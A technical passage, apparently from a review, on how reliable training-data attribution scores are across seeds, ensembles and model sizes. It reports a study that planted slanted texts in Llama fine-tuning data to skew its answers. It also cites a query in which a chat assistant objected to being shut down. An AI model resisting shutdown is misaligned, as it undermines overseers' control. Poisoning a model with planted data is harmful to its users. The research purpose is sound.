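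1. Start two models from different random weights, a main model and an auxiliary one, and train both on all the data.
2. After each epoch, draw a random batch and add the example being scored. Compute the batch's average Grad-Dot score for the query in the main model.
3. Do the same with another random batch that leaves out the example.
4. Compute the first quantity in the auxiliary model and subtract it from both results. This is meant to remove trends that both models share.
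5. After the last epoch, there is one list of values with the example and another without it. Try many thresholds for telling the lists apart, calculate α, β and μ at each one, and keep the μ with the largest magnitude.

Both models train on the example throughout. The algorithm leaves the example out only when calculating some of the Grad-Dot scores, so it never uses a model trained without that example. In effect, it compares the distributions of the scores that TracIn adds up.

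Keeping the largest μ can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose each list has 100 values, and one value from the list with the example and three from the list without it are above some threshold. This gives a μ of 0.45, although the difference between one and three could easily be due to chance.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

*f-INE* tests consistency by training a small network on part of MNIST several times with the data in different orders. It compares the sets of images selected in two runs by dividing the number of images in both sets by the number in at least one. The average is 0.938 for the paper's own algorithm, 0.736 for TRAK, 0.567 for influence functions and 0.564 for TracIn. If the sets are the same size, 0.938 means that they share about 97% of their images, and 0.567 means about 72%.

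Another test swapped the positions of the first two images of the digit one and kept the rest of the order unchanged. The score of one of the two images fell from 8.65 to 3.42 with influence functions and from 9.86 to 3.87 with TracIn, but only from 2.76 to 2.44 with f-INE.

Although f-INE's scores were more consistent, it was only slightly better than the much simpler TracIn at finding mislabeled images. When the researchers gave 20% of the MNIST images wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence, f-INE found 0.05% more of the wrong labels than TracIn, 3.83% more than influence functions and 13.85% more than TRAK. On CIFAR-10, it again performed about as well as TracIn and better than the other two.

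### Planted texts in a language model

The largest test used Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers added 50 negative texts about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to LIMA, a small set of example instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the model with LoRA. The share of negative answers to ten test questions rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion compared with training on the original data. The researchers then checked whether f-INE and LESS, which averages similar gradient measurements, ranked the added texts as influential.

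For Biden, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained over 60% of the planted texts, compared with 44% for LESS and about 20% for a random ranking. f-INE also did better for abortion. These figures are averages over three training runs.

The scores also varied less between runs. For each text, the researchers divided the standard deviation of its three scores by the size of their mean. For f-INE, this ratio was 64% lower on average over the whole dataset, and it was also lower for the most influential texts.

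Part of the 64% may come from how the researchers measured variation. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean produces a very large ratio when the scores are close to zero, as averages of positive and negative similarities often are. f-INE searches for the threshold that gives the largest difference, which pushes its scores away from zero. For one subtly slanted text, the score was 2.64 with f-INE and 0.04 with LESS. At those scores, a standard deviation of 0.04 would give LESS a ratio of 1, while a standard deviation of 0.9 would give f-INE a ratio of only 0.34.

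The researchers use the same text to explain why f-INE found more of the planted examples. The average gradient similarity was about the same with and without the text, but as they describe it, the batches without the planted text had a long tail of high values. Other texts in those batches could have produced that tail, so the high score may not reflect the influence of the planted text.

### Does f-INE need only one training run?

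*f-INE* describes the algorithm as needing a single training run, but the full version of the algorithm trains two models, which is still far fewer than hundreds of retrainings. Calculating gradients adds to the computation. For Llama, the researchers used 100 checkpoints from 15 epochs of training, so scoring every text required 100 passes over the data. LESS has the same requirement. With only 60 or 80 checkpoints, f-INE found fewer planted texts.

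Successive checkpoints can't fully replace separate runs, because each one starts from the weights of the one before. The researchers acknowledge that the measurements are not strictly independent. They try to reduce the dependence by using changes in loss instead of the loss itself and by subtracting the auxiliary model's values. These steps may remove a shared trend, but they can't show how another run would have ended. Nguyen and colleagues faced a similar problem when they counted five checkpoints of each run as separate models.

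### Variation from the initial weights

The definition of distributional attribution includes random initial weights, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues used many separately trained models in their experiments. Their method can therefore capture differences between starting points, but only those the trained models cover. Estimating the spread requires more than one model, since each model is a single draw.

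f-INE captures very little of this variation. Its auxiliary model has different initial weights, but the algorithm subtracts the same auxiliary value from both lists at each epoch. The gap between the lists at that epoch therefore comes entirely from the main model. In the example with two solutions, a single run would not reveal that the 10 is helpful from one starting point and harmful from the other.

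The consistency tests barely varied the models' starting weights. The MNIST test varied the data order, and all the Llama runs started from the same pretrained weights, with at most the small added LoRA weights differing at the start.

When training separate models, changing only the data order may produce most of the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters, five for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources added independently, the combined figure would be about 0.0105. These estimates are rough because each comes from only five models, but either source alone appears able to produce most of the spread in loss.

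This may not hold for influence scores. In K and Søgaard's MNIST test, new initial weights made Grad-Dot scores noticeably less consistent than a new data order did. Even if the data order alone were enough, f-INE would still miss most of the variation, because it uses different batches within one run and doesn't follow the separate training paths that different orders would produce.

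## How many trained models are needed and what averaging cannot repair

Averaging scores and predicting a range of outcomes both require several trained models, but neither approach determines how many. The number depends on whether the models are used to produce influence scores or to check whether the scores are right. In the usual check, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), Park and colleagues train five models on each of 100 random halves of the data. An ensemble of ten models therefore takes ten trainings to produce its scores and 500 to check them.

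Someone using a method that others have tested doesn't have to repeat the test, so the compute it requires shouldn't count against the method. But noise in the test can make good scores look bad.

### Noise in the models that check the scores

The factor that Vary and colleagues use for noise in the retrained models, √(1 + r/R), has a short derivation. Averaging the outputs of R models trained on the same subset gives F, the average over all possible trainings on that subset, plus some leftover noise. The noise is unrelated to the outputs that the scores predict, so it leaves the covariance unchanged. It does raise the variance of the measured outputs across subsets, from Var(F) to

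Var(F) + Var(noise)/R = Var(F) × (1 + r/R)

where r is the noise variance of one training divided by Var(F). Dividing the covariance by the larger standard deviation gives

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + r/R)

The table applies this to their median values of r and gives the share of the true correlation that remains.

| Dataset and network | r | 1 seed per subset | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
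|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, while BERT and GPT-2 started from pretrained ones. For GPT-2, the seed controlled only the data order and dropout. Because of these differences, these results don't mean that image models are always noisier than language models.

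For a given query, the factor is the same for every attribution method, so noisy retraining has little effect on which method scores highest, but it makes LDS values hard to compare across datasets. With five seeds, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would score about 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on QNLI. Bae, Lin and colleagues adapted the number of seeds to the task, training 100 models per subset for small regression tasks, 20 for CIFAR-10, 10 for MNIST and 5 for language tasks, according to the preprint of their SOURCE paper, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024).

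The ratio r also depends on how much data each retraining leaves out. If the effects of single examples are additive, the variance of F across random subsets is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share of the data each subset keeps. Leaving out 1% instead of half makes this variance about 25 times smaller, which would raise r on CIFAR-10 from 3.43 to about 87. Leaving out one image of 50,000 would raise it to about 43,000. Retraining once without each image, using a new seed every time, would give measured effects that have a correlation of only about 0.005 with the true ones.

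### Checking scores with fewer trainings

Vary and colleagues reduce the number of retrainings by estimating the noise and subtracting it, a correction that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. They train two models on each subset. Both models have the same F, so their outputs differ only because of noise, and half the average squared difference estimates the noise variance. Averaging the two outputs halves the noise variance, and subtracting the remaining half from the variance of the averages across subsets estimates Var(F).

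For example, if the noise variance is 3.43 and the averaged outputs have a variance of 2.715, subtracting half the noise variance (1.715) leaves 1. A measured correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.30 × √2.715, or 0.49.

Without the correction, a fixed training budget forces a trade-off, because more seeds per subset leave fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. The paper's bounds imply that halving the error takes about eight times as many trainings without the correction but four times as many with it. With it, two seeds per subset were enough to reproduce an ordinary five-seed LDS, and the total number of retrainings fell by a factor of 2.1 to 5.2. On CIFAR-10, the two-seed correction also removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds without correction.

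The correction is incomplete for the noisiest queries because the researchers never let the estimate of Var(F) fall below a quarter of the observed variance. They set this limit to avoid dividing by a variance close to zero. With two seeds, it takes effect when r is above 6.

Using few subsets also biases the LDS. With M subsets, the expected Spearman correlation is ρ + 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's tau. If the outputs are normally distributed, a ρ of 0.48 corresponds to a τ of 0.33, so the bias is about −0.09 with four subsets and −0.004 with 100. When Vary and colleagues corrected this bias for TRAK on CIFAR-10, the LDS from 32 subsets was as accurate as the uncorrected LDS from 96.

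### Noise in the models that produce the scores

The same derivation applies to the scores. Let c be the variance of the noise in one model's predicted outputs, divided by the variance of the predictions from expected scores. Averaging over E models divides the noise variance by E, so

correlation with E models = ceiling / √(1 + c/E)

The ceiling is the correlation that an unlimited ensemble would reach.

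Estimating c requires two trained models but no retraining on subsets. If the two models' noise is independent, their predictions have a correlation of 1/(1 + c). For random subsets of a fixed size, this correlation equals the Pearson correlation between the two models' lists of scores for the query. In K and Søgaard's MNIST experiment, Grad-Dot scores from networks with different initial weights had a correlation of 0.782, which gives a c of about 0.28.

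For TRAK, c is much larger. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues report an LDS of 0.271 with 20 models and 0.413 with 100, which the formula fits with a c of about 49 and a ceiling of about 0.51. On QNLI, they report 0.416 with 10 models and 0.589 with 100, which gives a c of about 13 and a ceiling of about 0.62. The table shows how much of the ceiling an ensemble reaches at these values of c.

| Scores | c | 1 model | 5 models | 10 models | 20 models | 100 models |
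|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot, small MNIST task | 0.28 | 88% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| TRAK, QNLI | 13 | 27% | 53% | 66% | 78% | 94% |
| TRAK, CIFAR-10 | 49 | 14% | 30% | 41% | 54% | 82% |

These values of c are rough, because Park and colleagues' experiments differ in settings such as projection size. For TRAK, c covers changes in the projections and training subsets as well as the seed. Still, the formula is fairly accurate on CIFAR-2, where the LDS values for one and five models imply about 0.48 for 100 models, and the measured value was 0.516.

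Vary and colleagues tested the formula more carefully by estimating c from a small ensemble, forecasting the LDS of larger ones, and comparing the forecasts with measurements on separate retrained models. On CIFAR-10, they used up to 30 models for EK-FAC and up to 30 training runs for SOURCE. On QNLI, they used 20 models for EK-FAC and 20 runs for TracIn, and on WikiText-2, ten for each method. The forecasts for these three methods and TRAK were close to the measured LDS, within 0.005 on WikiText-2, so the measured curves flatten as the formula implies.

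Reaching 95% of the ceiling takes about 9c models, which is three for Grad-Dot on the small MNIST task, about 120 for TRAK on QNLI, and about 450 for TRAK on CIFAR-10. The later models add little. On CIFAR-10, TRAK's LDS is 0.41 with 100 models. The next 100 would add about 0.04, and 200 more about 0.02.

The formula assumes that the noise has finite variance. K and Søgaard's influence functions probably violated this assumption, since averaging over 20 networks did not make them more consistent.

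A low c also doesn't make every score reliable. c compares the total variance of the noise over all training examples with the total variance of the expected scores, and a few examples with large scores can make up most of the second total. For an example with a small effect, the noise can be many times larger than the effect even if c is below 1.

### Why the curve levels off below 1

Averaging over an unlimited number of trained networks would remove all the noise from the scores but leave their bias, which puts a ceiling on their accuracy. Grad-Dot reached 99% of its ceiling with ten networks, but the ceiling can be very low. The closely related TracIn had an LDS of only 0.056 on CIFAR-2, even with 100 models.

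The two formulas make it possible to separate the causes of a low LDS. For TRAK on CIFAR-10, the ceiling of 0.51 still includes the noise from using five retrained models per subset. Dividing by 0.77 removes it and gives about 0.66. The measured LDS with 20 models is then roughly

0.66 × 0.54 × 0.77 ≈ 0.27

The factor 0.66 comes from bias, 0.54 from noise in the scores and 0.77 from noise in the retrained models. A larger ensemble improves only the 0.54.

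For GPT-2 on WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464 with ten EK-FAC models and five seeds per subset. Correcting for retraining noise raises this to about 0.48. Even if c were as high as 5, averaging over infinitely many models would raise the LDS only to about 0.59, so most of the gap between the measured score and 1 comes from bias.

Some of the gap could come from the LDS itself, which adds up the scores of single examples. If the true effects don't add up, no list of scores can reach an LDS of 1. Fitting the scores directly to the outputs of retrained models by regression is one way to find out how well such a list can do. Ilyas and colleagues call the result a datamodel. Park and colleagues treat datamodels as close to the best possible scores and found that they predict retraining well, so the assumption that effects add up is probably not the main obstacle.

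### More accurate curvature

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents ASTRA, a method meant to reduce the bias in multiplying a gradient by the inverse curvature matrix. ASTRA combines EK-FAC with the repeated steps of LiSSA.

LiSSA avoids EK-FAC's fixed error, but it converges slowly. With a step size of α, each LiSSA step multiplies the remaining error in a direction by 1 − α(h + λ), where h is the curvature and λ the damping. The highest curvature limits α, so if that curvature is 100, α can be at most about 0.01. In a direction where h + λ is 0.01, each step removes only 0.01% of the remaining error, and about 90% of the original error is left after 1,000 steps.

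ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's answer and refines it with LiSSA steps rescaled by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature. If that estimate were exact, the error would shrink at the same rate in every direction. Where the estimate is wrong, the later steps correct the errors it introduces, because they use the actual curvature on batches of training examples. In the main experiments, 200 or 300 steps were enough.

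Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested ASTRA on small regression networks, image classifiers and GPT-2, and retrained between 1,000 and 10,000 models per setting to check the scores. With a single model, ASTRA influence functions had an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and ensembles often reached 0.6. The improvement was largest for a ResNet-9 trained on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images, where an ASTRA ensemble reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Some of that difference may come from averaging, but ASTRA also corrects error from EK-FAC's additional assumptions about convolution layers, such as that derivatives at different image positions are uncorrelated. ASTRA also improved SOURCE in most settings.

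If averaging over ten models raises the LDS from 0.5 to 0.6, c is about 0.5, and training 90 more models would add only about 0.01. The ResNet-9 result suggests that a better curvature estimate can add far more without extra training.

Averaging also helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. This may be because, under the formula, the same reduction in noise raises the LDS more when the ceiling is higher. With a c of 0.5, an unlimited ensemble would raise an LDS of 0.25 to 0.31, and an LDS of 0.5 to 0.61. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the limiting factor is the accuracy of the curvature calculation in some settings and an assumption behind influence functions, such as a single minimum, in others, and that averaging reduces the harm from the latter.

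Averaging scores across models doesn't fix every faulty assumption behind influence functions. Models trained from different starting points end in different minima, so averaging their scores covers some of the solutions that retraining could reach. But if all the models stopped training early, each score is still calculated as if training had converged, and averaging doesn't correct that error.

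Leaving out low-curvature directions clearly lowered the LDS on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The researchers tested this by computing scores using only the directions whose curvature was above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Stopping LiSSA early suppresses the same low-curvature directions, because stopping after J steps has about the same effect as adding damping of 1/(αJ). In the example with a step size of 0.01, stopping after 1,000 steps adds damping of 0.1, ten times the value of h + λ in the slow direction.

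Heavy damping, early stopping and projection to a few directions can all cause this kind of bias, and every model in an ensemble shares it. Reducing the damping may lower the bias but make the scores noisier, because small differences between models change the scores the most in directions with low curvature. The less biased scores could then need a larger ensemble.

ASTRA must also repeat its steps for every query. With 200 steps and batches of 256, one query requires curvature calculations on 51,200 examples, about one pass through a dataset of 50,000. Each calculation takes roughly twice as much compute as an ordinary gradient. Training one more CIFAR-10 model for 24 epochs takes 24 passes. For a handful of queries, ASTRA therefore takes much less compute than a larger ensemble. Beyond about 100 queries, it takes more than training nine additional models.

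### Estimating influence by retraining on random subsets

Deng and colleagues divide attribution methods into retraining-based methods, which are accurate but take too much computation, and gradient-based methods, which are efficient but often fail for neural networks. An ensemble lies between the two. Whether it loses the efficiency of influence functions depends on how much retraining the alternatives need.

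Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a far more economical way to retrain than leaving out one example at a time. They train many models on random subsets that each contain 70% of the data. For a training example and a query, they then calculate

(share of models with the example that classify the query correctly) − (share of models without it that do)

In leave-one-out retraining, each reduced model provides information about a single example. Here every model helps to estimate the effects of all the examples at once, so the number of trainings doesn't grow with the dataset. Feldman and Zhang prove that with t models the expected squared error is at most

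1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2

where p is the share of the data that the subsets keep or the share they leave out, whichever is smaller. They trained 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. With p = 0.3 and t = 4,000, the typical error is at most about 0.035. Leave-one-out retraining would take about 100 trainings per example just to reach an error of 0.1, or five million for 50,000 examples.

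This estimator uses no gradients or curvature, so it avoids the bias of approximating them. But it estimates a slightly different quantity, an example's average effect in datasets that are 30% smaller.

The *Supplemental Material for “What Neural Networks Memorize and Why”* reports fairly stable influence estimates across two independent sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 models. Of the training-test image pairs with an estimated influence of at least 0.15 in either set, more than 70% met that threshold in both. Removing the training images in the high-influence pairs and retraining 100 times lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%, which confirms that the effects were real.

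Even with thousands of models, only large effects are detectable. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 high-influence pairs of training and test images, which involved just 2.9% of the test images. For most of these test images, only one training image had a large influence.

Doubov, Cao and colleagues studied how this estimator improves with more models in *How Many Trained Neural Networks Are Needed for Influence Estimation* (2022). They conclude that it needs a large number of models, but that the exact number is hard to give because it depends on the randomness of training and the difficulty of the test example.

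The number of models needed depends on how difficult the query is. If networks classify a query correctly half the time and each is trained on a 70% subset of the data, it takes about 1,900 models before a change of five percentage points in that rate equals two standard errors. If they are right 95% of the time, the share of correct answers varies less, and about 360 models are enough. Detecting a change of one percentage point on the harder query at the same threshold takes about 48,000. Even then, in a test of 50,000 training examples that had no effect, more than 2,000 would pass the threshold by chance.

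Retraining only part of the network saves time but can miss the effects. Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the CIFAR-100 data, then retrained only its last layer 4,000 times on random subsets. Each retraining took about 20 seconds, compared with four hours for the whole network. Only 38 training images had a large measured effect on their own classification, and the estimates of influence on test images were much worse. Feldman and Zhang take this as evidence that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers.

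### What the alternatives cost for 50,000 examples

Feldman and Zhang trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images. Each training took about four hours on one P100 graphics processor (160 epochs at about 1.5 minutes each), and the table assumes four hours for every training. The table includes datamodels, for which Ilyas and colleagues trained about 300,000 CIFAR-10 models, according to *Counterfactual Memorization* (2021).

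| Method | Trainings | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, one model | 1 | 4 hours |
| Influence functions, ensemble of ten | 10 | 40 hours |
| TRAK, 100 models | 100 | 17 days |
| Feldman and Zhang's estimator | 4,000 | 1.8 years |
| Leave-one-out, one training per example | 50,001 | 23 years |
| Datamodels | 300,000 | 137 years |
| Leave-one-out, 100 trainings per example | 5 million | 2,300 years |

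The times for TRAK, Feldman and Zhang's estimator and datamodels are somewhat too high, because models trained on subsets finish sooner. The times also leave out scoring, which for EK-FAC takes only a few passes through the data per model, compared with 160 for training. Park and colleagues likewise measure computation by the number of trained models because, they argue, training takes most of the time for large models.

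An ensemble of ten requires training ten models rather than one. To score every example, Feldman and Zhang's estimator needs 400 times as many trained models as the ensemble, and leave-one-out retraining needs thousands of times as many.

The comparison is less one-sided when accuracy is included. Retraining on more subsets keeps reducing the error of Feldman and Zhang's estimator, while the accuracy of an ensemble of influence functions eventually plateaus. TRAK comes closest to closing this gap. Park and colleagues report that it can match the LDS of datamodels on CIFAR-10 and QNLI with 100 to 1,000 times less computation time.

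For just one or two queries about a particular run with smooth training, though, MAGIC takes less compute than an ensemble of ten models and is far more accurate.

Direct retraining can also be the better choice for testing a few suspicious groups of examples. If removing a group changes the output by one standard deviation of the variation between seeds, then with eight trainings that include the group and eight that don't, the difference equals two standard errors. The result also has no bias from influence functions. For an effect one tenth as large, the same test takes 1,600 trainings in total.

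An ensemble can reduce the number of additional trainings this test needs. Its ten models have already been trained on all the data, so they can serve as the comparison, and each group requires only about seven more models, trained without that group. Someone could use the averaged scores to choose five groups and check them by training about 35 more models.

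## Language models that are too large to retrain

Few developers can afford to pretrain a large language model a second time just to check its influence scores. With only one run, they have no ensemble and can't estimate the variance between runs, however many scores they compute. Evidence about the scores' reliability has to come from other checks on the same model, from fine-tuning, and from smaller models.

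### Scores from models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues studied one pretrained model at each of four sizes: about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most queries, each a prompt with a completion, they scored at least 10 million sequences, only a fraction of the pretraining data.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checks its scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than against retraining. On small regression and image datasets, EK-FAC matches the PBRF about as well as LiSSA does, and better than Grad-Dot. These results are averages over ten seeds, but the paper describes each seed as selecting a new test example, not training a new network. The result is similar for the 810-million-parameter language model, averaged over five queries. The paper does not repeat the check on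 its three larger models or compare two models of the same size. For the largest model, it simplifies EK-FAC further to save memory, after finding that this reduced accuracy only slightly at 810 million parameters.

The top-ranked texts give some indirect evidence that the scores reflect something real about the 52-billion-parameter model. One query paired a prompt asking for false answers with a completion that named Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister. The 50 most influential sequences for that query included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. Random scores would be very unlikely to rank so many related texts at the top of 10 million sequences. Another model of the same size might still depend on different texts.

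Conclusions about kinds of text are safer than conclusions about single texts, because many sequences contribute to each output. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. The highest scores followed a power law, and for three queries the fitted distribution had infinite variance. A Pearson correlation between two models' scores could therefore depend on a handful of sequences, so a test of models trained with different seeds should also compare which sequences score highest in each.

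### Do the top-ranked texts have the right property?

*Under the Influence* tested whether influence functions find the training texts from which a model learned something. The researchers chose four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts as targets. They trained one GPT-2 model on all the data and another on data without the sentences that contained the target. For the queries that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the target.

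To focus on the target, they ranked sentences by how much more each influenced the correct answer than an incorrect one. With the best method, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the target for sentences such as "There are few cars". The highest share was 51% for two other phenomena and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was 35% with a model trained on openly licensed text and 26% with one trained on Wikipedia.

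The study compared three methods: a version of Grad-Cos, TrackStar, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the step that remeasures the curvature. It describes K-FAC as the most consistent across tasks because K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena and nearly as well as TrackStar on facts. The researchers trained a new model for each amount of data, from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and used two model sizes but only one seed. Differences between these models therefore mix the effects of data, size and training randomness.

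Training randomness may also have affected the choice of queries. Of 601 facts with enough support in the openly licensed text, the full model answered 52 correctly that the filtered model got wrong. The filtered model's overall accuracy was only 3.7 percentage points lower, or about 22 facts, so it must have answered about 30 correctly that the full model got wrong. The researchers attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, which could have changed some answers in either direction. The filtered model may therefore have missed some of the 52 facts for reasons unrelated to the removed sentences.

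The scores may be right even if few of the top-ranked sentences are target sentences. Most of the other top-ranked sentences for the grammatical phenomena had a related structure. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

The retraining experiments by Dai and colleagues support this explanation. Sentences that directly contained the phenomenon made up at most 34% of the 60,000 most influential sentences, and less than 19% for 14 of the 15 phenomena. Yet for all five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing the 60,000 most influential sentences without the phenomenon did more harm than removing 60,000 random sentences with it.

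Finding the target can also be too easy a test. In *Under the Influence*, BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, found the right reflexive pronouns every time, while the best influence method found them 30% of the time. Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest among those without the phenomenon. For 14 of the 15 phenomena, accuracy was either higher than after removing random sentences or less than two points lower. Sentences that resemble a query may have little effect on the model's answer.

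### Do different methods agree on the same model?

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training documents. Four used gradients, including an influence function, and the others used the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, then ranked 1,000 documents per model and dataset.

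Rank correlations were low between methods that used different kinds of information, and negligible between gradient and embedding methods. The pattern was similar across models. This disagreement isn't surprising, because embedding methods measure similarity between texts, while gradient methods estimate an effect on the loss.

The disagreement among the gradient methods is harder to explain. The rank correlation between the influence function and the simpler gradient scores was negligible, but one method's scores predicted fairly accurately which of two documents the other method would rank higher. The researchers conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents even when their full rankings differ.

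That conclusion is doubtful, because a full ranking consists of such pairs. If the simple scores predict 75% of pairs correctly, Kendall's tau, which is calculated from those pairs, must be about 0.5 or −0.5. Either sign is possible because the prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative. The two methods may therefore produce similar orders for some queries and reversed orders for others, which would average out to almost no correlation. Different sign conventions may also contribute, since the paper's influence formula has a minus sign that its gradient products lack. Someone who wants to remove harmful documents needs to know the sign, so scores that match only up to sign are a poor substitute.

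If two sets of scores each correlate above 0.71 with the true effects, they must correlate positively with each other. So when their correlation is zero or negative, at least one set has a correlation of 0.71 or lower with the true effects. High agreement is weaker evidence, because two gradient methods can share the same bias. Finding out which method is more accurate requires retraining, which Quirke and colleagues did with GPT-2.

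### Noise from the choice of queries

To explain why a model tends to refuse harmful requests, we use a sample of possible requests as queries, and another sample may give different scores. This variation doesn't arise when we explain why a model gave one particular answer, because there is only one query.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied refusals by a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They fitted a regression to predict the model's tendency to refuse from 75 features of its internal activity. They then took one gradient step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples and measured how the step would change the regression. They repeated the analysis with different sets of evaluation prompts, but always used the same starting model.

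Scores from a set of 5,326 harmful prompts and a set of 3,986 had a Spearman correlation of 0.862, and the two rankings shared 40 of their top 50 examples. The smaller set appears to be a subset of the larger one, so two separate samples would probably agree less. The rankings were much less stable with only 2,000 prompts per set.

The content of the prompts also mattered. When half of them were harmless, the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.627 to 0.721 with the scores from harmful prompts. That difference isn't noise, because the two sets of scores measure different things about the model. These exact figures may not apply to ordinary influence functions, since a fitted regression can be more sensitive to the choice of prompts than an average loss.

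### Fine-tuning from a fixed checkpoint

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) trained a model three times with different seeds on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and ranked the training examples by self-influence. The Spearman correlations between runs were 0.98 or 0.99. By contrast, K and Søgaard found a correlation near zero between influence scores from small networks with different initial weights.

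Self-influence is probably much easier to reproduce than influence on another example. It can't be negative when computed with a Gauss-Newton matrix, so it can't change sign between runs. It also depends heavily on the size of the example's gradient, which is small whenever the model classifies the example confidently. If the same examples are difficult in every run, their self-influence rankings will be similar.

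Fine-tuning should also make scores more stable, because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. In the earlier example with solutions at w = 2 and w = −2, suppose several runs start at 2 and end between 1.9 and 2.1. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, the score for removing the example 10 is

(w − 3)(w² − 10) / (4w)

This gives scores of 0.92 at w = 1.9 and 0.60 at w = 2.1, which have the same sign and roughly the same size. Like sampling near one solution, these runs would never produce the score of −3.75 at the other solution.

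The same argument applies to large networks if fine-tuning moves the weights only a short distance and the gradients and curvature change smoothly along the way. Vary and colleagues measured low noise when fine-tuning GPT-2 on WikiText-2, which is consistent with this argument, though their noisier CIFAR-10 experiment also used a different kind of model and data.

Fine-tuning runs that start from the same model can still differ, because the data order varies and a new output layer or LoRA weights may start from random values. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites a finding that changing only the fine-tuning seed changes about 8% of predictions on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) also reports significant variation in individual predictions on standard language tests.

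*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in the answers of models fine-tuned on the same instruction data with three seeds. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, while averages over seeds were steadier. An influence score that explains such a bias in one model can hardly apply unchanged to a model without it. Influence scores also varied between the Llama fine-tuning runs in *f-INE*.

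Less variation does not guarantee more reliable scores if each example also has less effect, as may have happened with Nguyen and colleagues' pretrained vision transformer.

Averaging scores over several fine-tuning runs is still practical for questions about fine-tuning data, because each run takes far less compute than pretraining. It can't show how the scores for pretraining data would change if the model were pretrained again.

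### Can small models stand in for large ones?

If small models responded to data the same way as large ones, a developer could train many small models and average their scores. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested part of this idea in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten datasets, such as Wikipedia, and compared the models' losses on six tests.

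The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with those of the largest models, though the small models took 175 times less compute to train. The smallest models, which took 370 times less compute, did worse on two question-answering tests. With only ten datasets, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.98. These experiments also changed the entire training set, and it is harder to determine whether models of different sizes agree on the effect of one text among millions.

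Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution scores across model sizes only on image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores from small networks and used them to predict the outputs of a much larger network retrained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with networks 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, prediction accuracy dropped sharply only when the networks were smaller than that.

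The small networks were therefore almost as useful as the large one, but none of them was very accurate. An LDS of about 0.2 means that the scores explain roughly 4% of the variance in the ranks of the outputs. Two sets of scores can both reach this LDS and still differ on most individual examples. The researchers also show test images for which the most helpful and most harmful training images overlap across model sizes, which suggests that the scores agree on at least some large effects.

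Their closest test for language models used scores from small models to choose pretraining texts for a model with 760 million parameters. The chosen texts worked better than random ones for every size of small model they tested. The benefit began to shrink when the large model used four times as much compute as the small one, a much smaller gap than the factor of 175 in the experiment with whole datasets.

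Grosse and colleagues' results give a reason for caution, because the most influential training sequences changed with model size. In one query, a chat assistant objected to being shut down. The top sequences for the 810-million-parameter model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a story about a computer called Hal that pleads with its crew to stay. Other queries showed the same shift from shared words to shared themes. For simple factual queries, though, the top 100 sequences often contained the relevant fact at every model size.

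With one model of each size, a difference between two models could come from the random seed, but a repeated shift in the same direction is more likely to come from size. These models' parameter counts also differ by a factor of 64, compared with at most 19 for the language models in the study by Khaddaj and colleagues.

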